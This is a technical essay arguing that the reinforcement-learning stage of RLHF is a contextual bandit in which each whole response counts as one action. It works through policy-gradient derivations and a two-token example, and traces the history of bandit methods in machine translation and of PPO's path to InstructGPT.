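# RLHF as a contextual bandit with a very large action space, and what this means for the choice of algorithm

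## How RLHF trains a language model, and what a contextual bandit is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about learning from rewards, then shifts the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

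In RLHF, an episode usually consists of the language model getting a prompt, writing one whole response and receiving one score. Statisticians and computer scientists call this kind of decision problem a contextual bandit. Much of reinforcement learning, by contrast, was developed for tasks in which each decision affects the situation in which the next is made, such as keeping a pole upright on a moving cart. The choice of algorithm for RLHF depends on how much this difference matters.

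### A language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the step until an end marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

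π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model predicts one token at a time, but multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response. If the three tokens of a short response had probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the response would have probability 0.02. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) uses a language model as a policy over whole responses. The model was a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in some tasks it wrote 24 tokens per response, which allows about 10¹¹³ different responses. That is too many to list, but one can still sample responses from the model and compute the exact probability of any given response.

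### The stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known RLHF recipe, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. Hired labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and the model trained on these demonstrations by next-token prediction. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model answers a question, where the original might have continued with more questions. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model later serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

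The second stage produces a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts the dataset held rankings by labelers, who put between four and nine responses in order, and each ranking yields a comparison for every pair in it (36 pairs from nine responses). Comparisons have a practical advantage over marks out of ten: Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores. To turn comparisons into scores, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

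P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The reward model is itself a language model, altered to output a single number r(x, y) and trained to assign high probability to the choices people made. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The preferences that the scores estimate are also noisy; Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

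Reinforcement learning is the third stage. It needs prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) but no further human labels, because the reward model now stands in for the labelers. The aim is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x comes from the set of prompts, y is a response sampled from π, and the last term is averaged over prompts. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over responses sampled from π, of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). The number β sets the price of moving. One can equally well charge the penalty to each response and work with a modified reward:

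R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

A response that is ten times as likely as under the reference policy loses about 2.3β from its score, and one that is less likely gains a little.

Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for using the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from concentrating on very few responses. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful, because a reward model fitted to comparisons of ordinary responses may give high scores to strange ones that no person ever judged. In their style experiments, they asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

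The recipe worked well enough to become standard. About 85% of the time, labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size. That figure reflects all three stages, not just reinforcement learning.

Some tasks don't need a reward model. If the prompt is a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program called a verifier can check the response and return 1 or 0. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how it went from a small final stage on roughly 10,000 prompts in the open model Tülu 3 to a large-scale central stage in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Both a verifier and a reward model supply an outcome reward, which is one score for a whole response.

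Whether the score comes from a learned reward model or a verifier affects how far it can be trusted, but not the form of the problem. In both cases, the policy receives a prompt, produces a response, and gets a score. The algorithm in *REBEL* (2024) assumes only that one can query r(x, y), which may be a fixed metric or a learned model. In practice, Lambert notes, many projects that train on verifiers set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero, which leaves expected reward as the whole objective. This seems reasonable, since there is less need to keep the policy close to responses a reward model can score reliably when there is no reward model.

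### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The name "bandit" comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, picks one on each turn, and sees what that machine pays. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the study of such problems back to 1933. For example, a website might have five headlines for the same story, each of which is an arm. It shows one headline to each visitor and counts a click as a reward of 1. The click data don't show how that visitor would have reacted to the other four, so the site has to show some visitors the headlines that look worse to find out whether they really are.

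In a contextual bandit, the learner sees relevant information before it chooses. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated Yahoo's front page as such a problem. On each trial, the algorithm observed features of the visitor and the available articles, chose one article, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The expected reward depends on both the visitor and the article. For example, a teenager is more likely to click on an article about iPods than on one about retirement plans. The learner therefore looks for a policy, a rule that maps contexts to arms, rather than a single best arm. On logs of more than 33 million events, the contextual algorithm drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard algorithm that ignored context.

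The article that a visitor sees has no influence, in this model, on who visits next. A Markov decision process (MDP) drops that restriction. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard definition, which has six parts:

- a set of states
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the learner has taken an action in the current one
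- a reward for each pair of state and action
- a distribution over starting states
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1

Lambert's example is a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. If the room is at 60°F, neither action earns an immediate reward, so a learner that considered only immediate rewards would have no reason to prefer either. Turning the heater on is still the right action because it leads to states that earn rewards. The learner has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to a reward that arrives much later, and many reinforcement learning methods exist for this purpose.

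A contextual bandit is the special case of an MDP in which every episode lasts for one action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) states that the reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit if actions have no effect on the next state.

### Return, value, advantage and policy gradient

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, each discounted by γ for every step of delay. RLHF normally sets γ to 1, so that nothing is discounted. The value function V(s) is the return that one should expect on average when starting from state s and following the current policy. Its companion Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage is the difference between them:

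A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

It measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average at that point.

These definitions are simpler in a contextual bandit because the policy takes only one action. The return is the reward, and the value of a prompt is the average score of the policy's responses to it. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, which the policy writes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a verifier scores them 1, 0 and 1. The value of the prompt is 0.7, so the two correct responses each have an advantage of +0.3 and the wrong one has an advantage of −0.7.

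Values can also be defined partway through a response. After half a proof, the value is the expected score if the policy finishes the proof from there, and it might drop sharply at the token where a mistake appears. We cannot observe this value directly, so a separate model, called the critic, has to learn to predict it.

The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ so that expected reward rises fastest. For a single prompt the expected reward is the sum over responses of π(y | x) · r(x, y). Only π depends on θ, and by the chain rule ∇π = π · ∇log π, so the gradient of the sum is itself an average over sampled responses:

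∇J = E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)].

Training with this formula means sampling a response, finding the change in parameters that would make it more likely, and scaling that change by the reward. The formula uses the reward only as a number, so the reward can come from a labeler, a reward model or a verifier without anyone having to differentiate through it. Since log π(y | x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, the usual software for training language models can compute the gradient.

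The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 for any parameters, so ∇log π(y | x) averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The advantage can therefore replace the reward, which makes individual samples less noisy without changing the average gradient. In the example above, raw rewards of 1, 0 and 1 make the correct responses more likely and have no effect when the wrong one is sampled, whereas advantages also make the wrong one less likely. The modified reward R from the previous section can also be treated as an ordinary score, even though it depends on the policy, because the extra term this dependence adds to the gradient averages to zero.

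For an MDP with many steps the formula keeps its shape and gains a sum, with a separate advantage for each action:

∇J = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

### Two descriptions of RLHF

Both vocabularies fit the third stage of RLHF. In the bandit description the prompt is the context, the whole response is the arm, and the score is the reward. In the MDP description, which Kaufmann and colleagues set beside it, the state is the prompt together with the tokens written so far, an action is the next token, and the reward stays at zero until the response is complete. (When labelers compare responses in the second stage, the closest relative is the "dueling" bandit, where one learns only which of two arms won. The reward model turns those duels into scores, and the third stage can then proceed as an ordinary contextual bandit.)

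The bandit description predates large language models. According to *One Framework to Rule Them All*, researchers who trained translation systems on user feedback already treated a full translated sentence as a single action. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) observes that the changes RLHF makes to standard reinforcement learning cast it as a contextual bandit. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment". They trained on it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm designed with long control tasks in mind, and used a value function initialised from the reward model.

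An algorithm for MDPs, such as PPO, will also run on a bandit. But PPO's critic is typically another large language model, which has to sit in memory and train alongside the policy, and it estimates a value for every token of a response that will receive only one score. Some of this may be unnecessary if the bandit description is right, but removing it could throw away useful information if the token-by-token description captures something the bandit leaves out. We therefore need to determine which kind of problem RLHF is and whether the answer changes which optimiser to use.

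## Why a whole response can be treated as one action

Both descriptions of RLHF are correct. They give the same expected reward and expected gradient for any policy, and we can derive one from the other in a few lines of algebra. The derivation relies on particular features of the usual training set-up, so it also shows which changes to that set-up would make the bandit description wrong.

### From tokens to responses

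In symbols, the state, the action and the next state at step t of the token-level MDP are

sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), aₜ = yₜ, sₜ₊₁ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ).

Only the last token earns a reward, which is r(x, y).

These states form a tree because each state contains all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. In the pole-balancing task, by contrast, many different sequences of pushes leave the pole at nearly the same angle. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is one response, and the bandit description keeps only the root and the leaves.

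Four conditions make this harmless:

- Appending a token to a text has only one possible result.
- The reward arrives once, at the end of the response.
- The discount factor is 1.
- The response has no influence on which prompt comes next.

Take the probability of an episode first. In any MDP, as Lambert writes it out, this is the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of every action and of every transition:

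P(episode) = P(x) × π(y₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, y₁) × π(y₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, y₂) × …

The first condition makes every transition factor equal 1. The remaining factors multiply to P(x) · π(y | x), which is the probability that a contextual bandit presents context x and the policy picks arm y. The second and third conditions make the return of the episode 0 + 0 + … + r(x, y), which is the reward of that arm. Both descriptions therefore give each pair of prompt and response the same probability and reward, so the expected reward is also the same. Under the fourth condition, one episode doesn't affect the next, so a learner can't gain by giving up reward now to reach a better prompt later.

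Any probability distribution over whole responses also determines the next-token probabilities. The probability of yₜ given y₁ … yₜ₋₁ is the total probability of the responses that start with y₁ … yₜ, divided by the total for those that start with y₁ … yₜ₋₁. The two descriptions therefore allow the same set of policies.

The KL penalty splits up in the same way. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so

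log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ),

and subtracting the same identity for the reference policy gives

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = Σₜ log(π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)).

Lambert describes two ways to apply the penalty. PPO implementations subtract each token's term from that token's reward, while a simpler algorithm called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out subtracts the sum of the terms from the response's score. Strictly speaking, subtracting the penalty token by token violates the second condition, because tokens in the middle of a response then have their own rewards. But the total reward is the same either way, and without discounting the objective depends only on that total.

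The gradients take one more step. The bandit gradient for a prompt is E[r(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x)], and by the identity above this equals

E[ Σₜ r(x, y) · ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ].

The token-level gradient replaces r(x, y) with Q(sₜ, yₜ), the average final score over all the ways the policy might continue after token yₜ. If we group the possible responses by their first t tokens, ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) is the same for every response in a group, and r(x, y) averages to Q(sₜ, yₜ) within the group. Replacing each score with its group average therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This holds at every position t, so the two gradients are equal in expectation. Subtracting V(sₜ) also leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason as with whole responses.

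### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response is two tokens long. The policy picks a as the first token with probability 0.6. It picks a as the second token with probability 0.5 if the first was a, and 0.25 if the first was b. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to responses whose two tokens match.

| Response | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 |
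| ab | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0 |
| ba | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0 |
| bb | 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 | 1 |

As a bandit, the problem has four arms, and the expected reward is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. As an MDP, it has two steps, and we can work backwards. The expected reward is 0.5 after the policy writes a and 0.75 after it writes b, so at the prompt it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75, which is also 0.60.

The KL terms for the tokens add up to the KL term for the whole response. If the reference policy chooses a or b with equal probability at each step, it gives each response probability 0.25. For the response ba, the token terms are log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22 and log(0.25/0.5) = −0.69. Before rounding, they sum to the whole-response term, log(0.10/0.25) = −0.92.

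For the gradient, consider the probability p of starting with a, which is now 0.6. As p rises, the log-probability of a response that starts with a grows at the rate 1/p, or 1.67, and that of a response that starts with b changes at the rate −1/(1 − p), or −2.5. The bandit formula uses the two rewarded responses and gives

0.30 × 1 × 1.67 + 0.30 × 1 × (−2.5) = −0.25.

The token-level formula uses the two possible first tokens and their Q values:

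0.6 × 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 × (−2.5) = −0.25.

Both tell the policy to start with a less often, which is sensible given that b leads to a reward more often.

Raising the probability of a second a after a first one increases the expected reward at a rate of 0.6, because the policy reaches that state 60% of the time. *One Framework to Rule Them All* derives the same reduction by unrolling the value function token by token. One line drops the probability of moving between states on the grounds that transitions are deterministic. But that probability includes the policy's chance of choosing the token that leads to the next state, and without it the rate in our example would be 1. The derivation still ends with the right gradient because a later line averages over responses sampled from the policy, which restores the missing weight.

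The equality is between averages, and the two descriptions lead to different ways of estimating them. Suppose we want to estimate the −0.25 from a single sampled response. Under the bandit description, we would compare the response's reward with the prompt's value, 0.6, which gives an estimate of 0.67 from aa, −1 from ab, 1.5 from ba and −1 from bb. Under the MDP description, we would use the advantage of the first token, which is −0.1 for a and +0.15 for b. This gives an estimate of −0.17 from any response that starts with a and −0.375 from any that starts with b. Both methods average −0.25, but the standard deviation is about 0.95 for the bandit estimate and 0.10 for the MDP estimate.

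This example favors the token-level estimator, but it uses token values that we could work out by hand. For a language model, a critic has to learn those values, and its errors can bias the gradient, so we need experiments to tell whether token-level estimates speed up learning in practice. The reduction to a bandit doesn't answer that question or determine which estimator to use. One can accept the bandit description and still train a critic, or start from the MDP and use whole-response scores.

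### What happens when a condition fails

In ordinary RLHF, the only randomness during a response comes from the policy's own draws, so the policy has nothing external to react to. This changes when a search tool or a user writes part of the text. In a small variant of the example, a program inserts a or b at random after the model's first token, and the model earns 1 if its next token repeats the inserted one. Any response fixed in advance earns 0.5 on average, while a policy that reads the inserted token before continuing can earn 1. The best behaviour is then a rule for reacting to the inserted token, which a list of complete responses can't represent.

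The bandit description remains correct when rewards arrive partway through a response, but it becomes wasteful. If a grader scores every line of a proof, the sum of those scores still depends only on the prompt and the response, so using it as the reward for a single action leaves the best policy unchanged. However, using only the sum discards information about which lines earned the score, and the learner then has to work that out from many samples. Kaufmann and colleagues point to a related difference from the control tasks used in much of the earlier RLHF research, where researchers usually assume that a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards for its steps. A reward model fitted under this assumption tends to give high rewards to steps that occur often in preferred trajectories, even though people compared only whole trajectories. A reward model that outputs one score per response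 doesn't assign rewards to individual steps.

Discounting mostly distorts the objective. With a discount factor of 0.99, a correct answer is worth about 0.37 at the start of a 100-token response and about 0.00004 at the start of a 1,000-token one. The discounted reward is still a function of the prompt and the response, so it could define a bandit, but one that heavily favours short answers. Lambert explains the usual discount factor of 1 as a way to make reinforcement learning algorithms treat every token as part of the same action. One exception is the formula that *One Framework to Rule Them All* gives for the REINFORCE++ algorithm, in which a token's share of the final score shrinks with its distance from the end of the response. The update then weights early tokens less than late ones, so it is no longer one number multiplied by the gradient of the response's log-probability.

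Conversations violate the fourth condition. A model that asks a clarifying question may get a low score for that response and a much higher one for the next, because the user's reply supplies what was missing. A bandit learner that sees only the first score will learn not to ask. *One Framework to Rule Them All* notes that, in the general theory, a policy should also learn to reach states with plentiful rewards, and should be trained on the states it actually visits. Standard RLHF draws prompts independently from a fixed dataset, so the policy cannot reach better states by changing its responses. Lambert's comparison of the two settings lists the horizon of RLHF as "often" a single step, with longer horizons for multi-turn tasks.

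Kaufmann and colleagues observe that standard algorithms assume a fixed reward function, while many RLHF projects keep updating the reward model as training proceeds. Ouyang and colleagues mention that, for InstructGPT, one can collect comparisons on the current best policy, use them to train a new reward model, and then train a new policy. The responses from one round then affect the rewards in the next. Treating tokens as actions wouldn't help with this, because the change happens between episodes. The reduction to a bandit still holds for any run in which the reward model stays frozen.

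### Where the bandit description came from

The machine translation researchers who treated whole sentences as actions started from structured prediction, the task of predicting an output with many connected parts, such as a sentence or a parse tree. Translation systems are usually trained on sentences paired with professional translations. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) asked whether a system could learn from a single score for the translation it produced, without seeing a correct one. They had in mind a user who adapts the system to personal needs by rating its translations. In their experiment, they simulated this user with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and hid the reference from the learner. Translation quality improved, and the results were comparable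 to those of methods that received more informative feedback.

A few months later, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, stated the connection to reinforcement learning explicitly. They describe their algorithms as "one-state MDPs with context" in which choosing an action means predicting a structured output, and they note that such problems also go by the name of contextual bandits. The learner repeats a short loop:

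1. It receives an input, such as a sentence to translate.
2. It samples one output from its current probability model.
3. It receives a loss between 0 and 1 for that output.
4. It changes the model's weights to make the output less likely, by an amount that grows with the loss.

The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with sentence length, and the learner gets feedback on only one of them. Training is still feasible because the update needs only the sampled output's loss and the gradient of its log-probability.

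*Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) applies the same loop to neural networks that write a translation word by word. The network multiplies word probabilities to get the probability of a sentence, and the update multiplies the loss of the whole sentence by the gradient of its log-probability. The update therefore treats the sentence as one action, as in the reduction at the start of this section. The experiment started from a French-to-English model trained on proceedings of the European Parliament and used one score per sentence to adapt it to other kinds of text. This raised BLEU by 4.08 points on news commentary and 5.89 on TED talks. The scores were again simulated from hidden reference translations, so the experiment shows that one score per sentence can carry enough information to learn from, but it does not show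 how well the method would cope with inconsistent human ratings.

The neural version needed a warm start, so Kreutzer and colleagues first trained the model on ordinary translation pairs. A policy that begins with random outputs would hardly ever find a good one. RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, which has the same effect. *One Framework to Rule Them All* finds no marked algorithmic difference between this earlier line of work and the use of RLHF on large language models. That seems right for the core update, but the loop of Kreutzer and colleagues had no KL penalty and no reward model that a policy could exploit.

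"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", the InstructGPT paper, describes RLHF both as a bandit problem, where the whole response is one action, and token by token. Its bandit environment presents a random user prompt, receives a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. The next two sentences of the paper add a KL penalty at each token and mention a value function. The two descriptions are consistent because the per-token penalties add up to a penalty on the whole response, and a value function is one way to estimate the gradient, which is the same in both.

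Surveys and commentaries make the same reduction, usually in a sentence or two. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, start from a token-level process and note that RLHF sets the discount factor to 1 and treats the full sequence as the action, "casting the problem as contextual bandits". Their token-level process is a partially observable MDP, in which the learner sees only part of the true state. This fits language well, because a text rarely contains everything that determines whether a reader will like the response. The reduction still holds as long as the policy cannot observe the hidden part until the response is complete. The reward of an arm is then an average over the hidden circumstances, and bandit theory allows for noisy rewards.

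ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* starts from the same observation, that a language model in RLHF maps prompts directly to distributions over responses, and calls the problem a contextual bandit "at best". It goes further by arguing that RLHF isn't really online reinforcement learning, because the policy never interacts with anything outside itself. The policy writes the responses and a reward model fitted to old comparisons scores them, so no new information comes in. This second argument is separate from the bandit reduction and depends on where the score comes from. It has some force for a frozen reward model, whose scores contain no human judgements beyond the comparisons it was trained on, but much less for a verifier. Running tests on a piece of code can provide information that nobody had before, although the problem is still a contextual bandit.

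### When the feedback is a comparison

So far each response has come with a score. When people compare responses instead, the problem is a dueling bandit, in which the learner picks two arms for the same context and sees only which one won. Kaufmann and colleagues also use the term "multi-duel" for comparisons of more than two arms, which covers the rankings that labelers produced for InstructGPT. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of winning depend only on the difference between rewards, so duels can identify the best response to a prompt but not its absolute reward.

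Treating each pair of responses as one action turns a dueling bandit into an ordinary one. The two-token example has four responses and therefore 16 ordered pairs, and the reward of a pair records which member won. Sokolov and colleagues train translation systems this way. They draw one output from the model and the other from a copy with the sign of every weight reversed, which favours outputs that the model scores poorly. The learner incurs a loss if the output from the original model turns out to be the worse one. The update is the same as for single outputs, except that the probability of the pair replaces the probability of one output.

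In experiments on translation and on finding noun phrases, the pairwise method learned the fastest of the three methods compared, even though a bare preference holds less information than a score and there are far more pairs than outputs. One of the other methods had a better theoretical rate of convergence, but it divides by the probability of the sampled output, which is often tiny, and its gradient estimates were far noisier. The feedback was simulated from correct answers, but the result suggests that the noise of an estimator can matter more than the amount of information in each piece of feedback.

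Reversing the weights works less well when a neural network writes word by word. In the older, linear model, it reverses the ranking of whole sentences, but a neural network normalises its probabilities at every word, so one can reverse only its ranking of the next word. Kreutzer and colleagues found that doing this throughout a sentence produced text that was neither fluent nor related to the source, so they reversed the ranking at one random position and sampled all the other words normally. Even when the whole sentence is the action, the policy still generates it one word at a time, which limits how one can choose which actions to try.

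Theorists have also moved in the opposite direction, from dueling bandits to MDPs. Kaufmann and colleagues describe how Novoseller and colleagues (2020) extended a dueling-bandit algorithm to problems with many states, where the learner must also find out how its actions change the state. A single response doesn't require this extra learning, because the result of appending a token to a text is already known. Kaufmann and colleagues regard this as the main appeal of the bandit formulation.

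Dueling bandits also cover a case that ordinary bandits can't represent. Lambert and colleagues warn that people's measured preferences may not be transitive. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of scores can reproduce their choices, and no response is best. A dueling learner can still look for a policy that wins at least half of its duels against any other. If the three preferences are equally strong, that policy chooses each response a third of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model must give each response a single score, so fitting one removes the cycle before the third stage begins.

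## How language-model training came to use PPO

When Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with PPO in 2019, the algorithm was two years old and had been developed for a different kind of problem. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In a typical robot task, the policy reads the positions and speeds of the joints at each time step and chooses how hard to push each joint, and the reward depends mostly on how far the robot moves.

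Several things make such tasks hard. The policy starts as a network with random weights, so at first the robot can barely move. Episodes often last hundreds of steps. The tasks can also involve chance. In one, the simulation pelts a humanoid robot with cubes and makes it get up off the ground. Every sample also takes simulation time. Each part of PPO deals with one or more of these difficulties.

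### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

A push at step 10 affects the rewards of all later steps, but so do hundreds of later pushes and perhaps a few cubes. The return is therefore a very noisy measure of that one push. PPO's critic reduces the noise by predicting the return from each state, so that one can judge a step by the state it leads to:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward for the step. A positive δₜ means that the step went better than the critic predicted. This estimate contains little noise from later steps, but it is only as good as the critic, which also starts from random weights. Generalised advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), is a compromise between this estimate and the full return:

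Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first term remains. At λ = 1, each of the critic's later predictions is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(sₜ). A lower λ gives less noise but more bias if the critic is wrong. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues set λ to 0.95 throughout.

To see what λ does in RLHF, take a three-token response that earns a reward of 1 at the end, with no discounting and no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.5 at the prompt, 0.7 after the first token and 0.4 after the second.

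| Token | Prediction before it | δ | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.27 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The critic's prediction drops after the second token, so training with λ = 0 makes that token less likely. Training with λ = 1 makes it more likely, because the response scored higher than the critic had predicted before that token.

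For a token k places before the last, the final reward enters the estimate with weight λᵏ. At λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.60 for ten places, 0.08 for fifty and 0.006 for a hundred. In a long response, the updates to the early tokens therefore depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions, which is a serious problem if the critic is inaccurate.

The critic has a second use in robotics and games that ordinary RLHF does not need. PPO collects experience in fixed-length segments, 2,048 steps for the robot benchmark and 128 for Atari, and a segment can end mid-episode. The critic's prediction for the last state then stands in for the rewards that would have followed. A language model normally finishes its response before the reward model scores it, so there are no cut-off rewards to estimate.

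### Several passes over each batch

The policy gradient is an average over samples from the current policy. After a single update the policy has changed, and strictly speaking the samples are out of date. Discarding them would waste a lot of simulation, so PPO makes several passes over each batch and corrects for the change with the importance ratio

ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ),

where π_old is the policy that collected the batch. If an action had probability 0.2 under π_old and has probability 0.3 now, its ratio is 1.5 and its advantage counts one and a half times. The quantity to maximise is the average of ρₜÂₜ. Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of this average is the ordinary policy gradient.

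The robot experiments made ten passes over each batch of 2,048 steps in minibatches of 64, or 320 updates per batch. This makes good use of the samples, but the ratio corrects only for the changed choice of action in the states that the old policy visited. A robot that moves differently will reach other states, where the old advantages may be misleading. A bad update also spoils the next batch, because the damaged policy collects it.

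### From a trust region to clipping

An earlier algorithm, TRPO, limits the damage with a constraint. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) derives a procedure that guarantees every update improves the policy, then makes several approximations to get a practical algorithm. TRPO maximises the average of ρₜÂₜ while keeping the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over states, below a fixed limit. To find each update, it approximates the objective by a linear function and the constraint by a quadratic one, then solves the resulting problem with the conjugate gradient method.

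TRPO worked well on simulated swimming, hopping and walking. The PPO paper's complaint about it is practical: it is relatively complicated, and it is incompatible with networks that use dropout or that share parameters between policy and critic. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective to the average of

min( ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Âₜ ),

where "clip" moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. Take ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage. Once the action is 20% more likely than under the old policy, the objective stops rising, and this sample no longer pushes the policy any further. With a negative advantage, the push stops once the action is 20% less likely. The minimum matters when a ratio has moved the wrong way, say to 1.5 for an action with a negative advantage. The unclipped term then applies, and the gradient still pulls the ratio back.

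Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven robot tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. The version with neither averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than the random policy on one task. Some limit on the size of updates was therefore needed in these experiments, but which limit they used mattered much less. All versions made ten passes over each batch, and a limit probably matters most when data is reused this much.

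The KL terms in TRPO and PPO measure the distance from the policy that collected the latest batch, so the point of comparison changes with every batch. They are easy to confuse with RLHF's separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

PPO was not always the strongest algorithm in its own paper's tests. Across 49 Atari games, it had the highest average reward over all of training in 30, but over the last 100 episodes a more complicated algorithm called ACER won 28 games and PPO won 19. The PPO paper mainly claims a favourable balance between simplicity, training time and the number of samples needed. Its introduction also identifies a need for algorithms that work on many problems without much tuning, a quality that makes an algorithm attractive to people in other fields.

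### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought human comparisons into modern deep reinforcement learning a month before the PPO paper appeared. People compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and their choices were used to train a reward model. The policies were trained to maximise the predicted reward, using TRPO for simulated robots and advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari games. A2C is a policy gradient method that has a critic but lacks PPO's clipping.

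Christiano and colleagues write that, in principle, they could have used any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the domain. They chose policy gradient methods because their reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, and they wanted methods that could cope with a changing reward. TRPO relies on its trust region for exploration, which can be too little when the reward changes, so they tuned its entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices random.

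Two years later Ziegler and colleagues, including Christiano, extended this work to language models. They used the PPO implementation in Baselines, OpenAI's open-source library of reinforcement learning algorithms. They set the discount factor to 1, made four passes over each batch and left most other settings at their defaults. For the style tasks, the learning rate was about a twentieth of the one used in PPO's robot benchmark, which makes sense because the policy starts as a competent language model. They gave no reason in the paper for choosing PPO over other algorithms.

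PPO worked, but slowly. In one controlled experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as the reward, which let them estimate the highest reward attainable at each distance from the reference policy. After two million responses, PPO's reward was still well below that maximum, but longer training closed most of the gap.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summarising Reddit posts, with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Their main change to the algorithm was to give the critic its own network, initialised from the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for both policy and critic, and the critic's early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. This problem hardly arises for a robot whose network starts out random, because it has no pretraining to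 lose. With separate networks, Stiennon and colleagues got higher rewards but used more memory.

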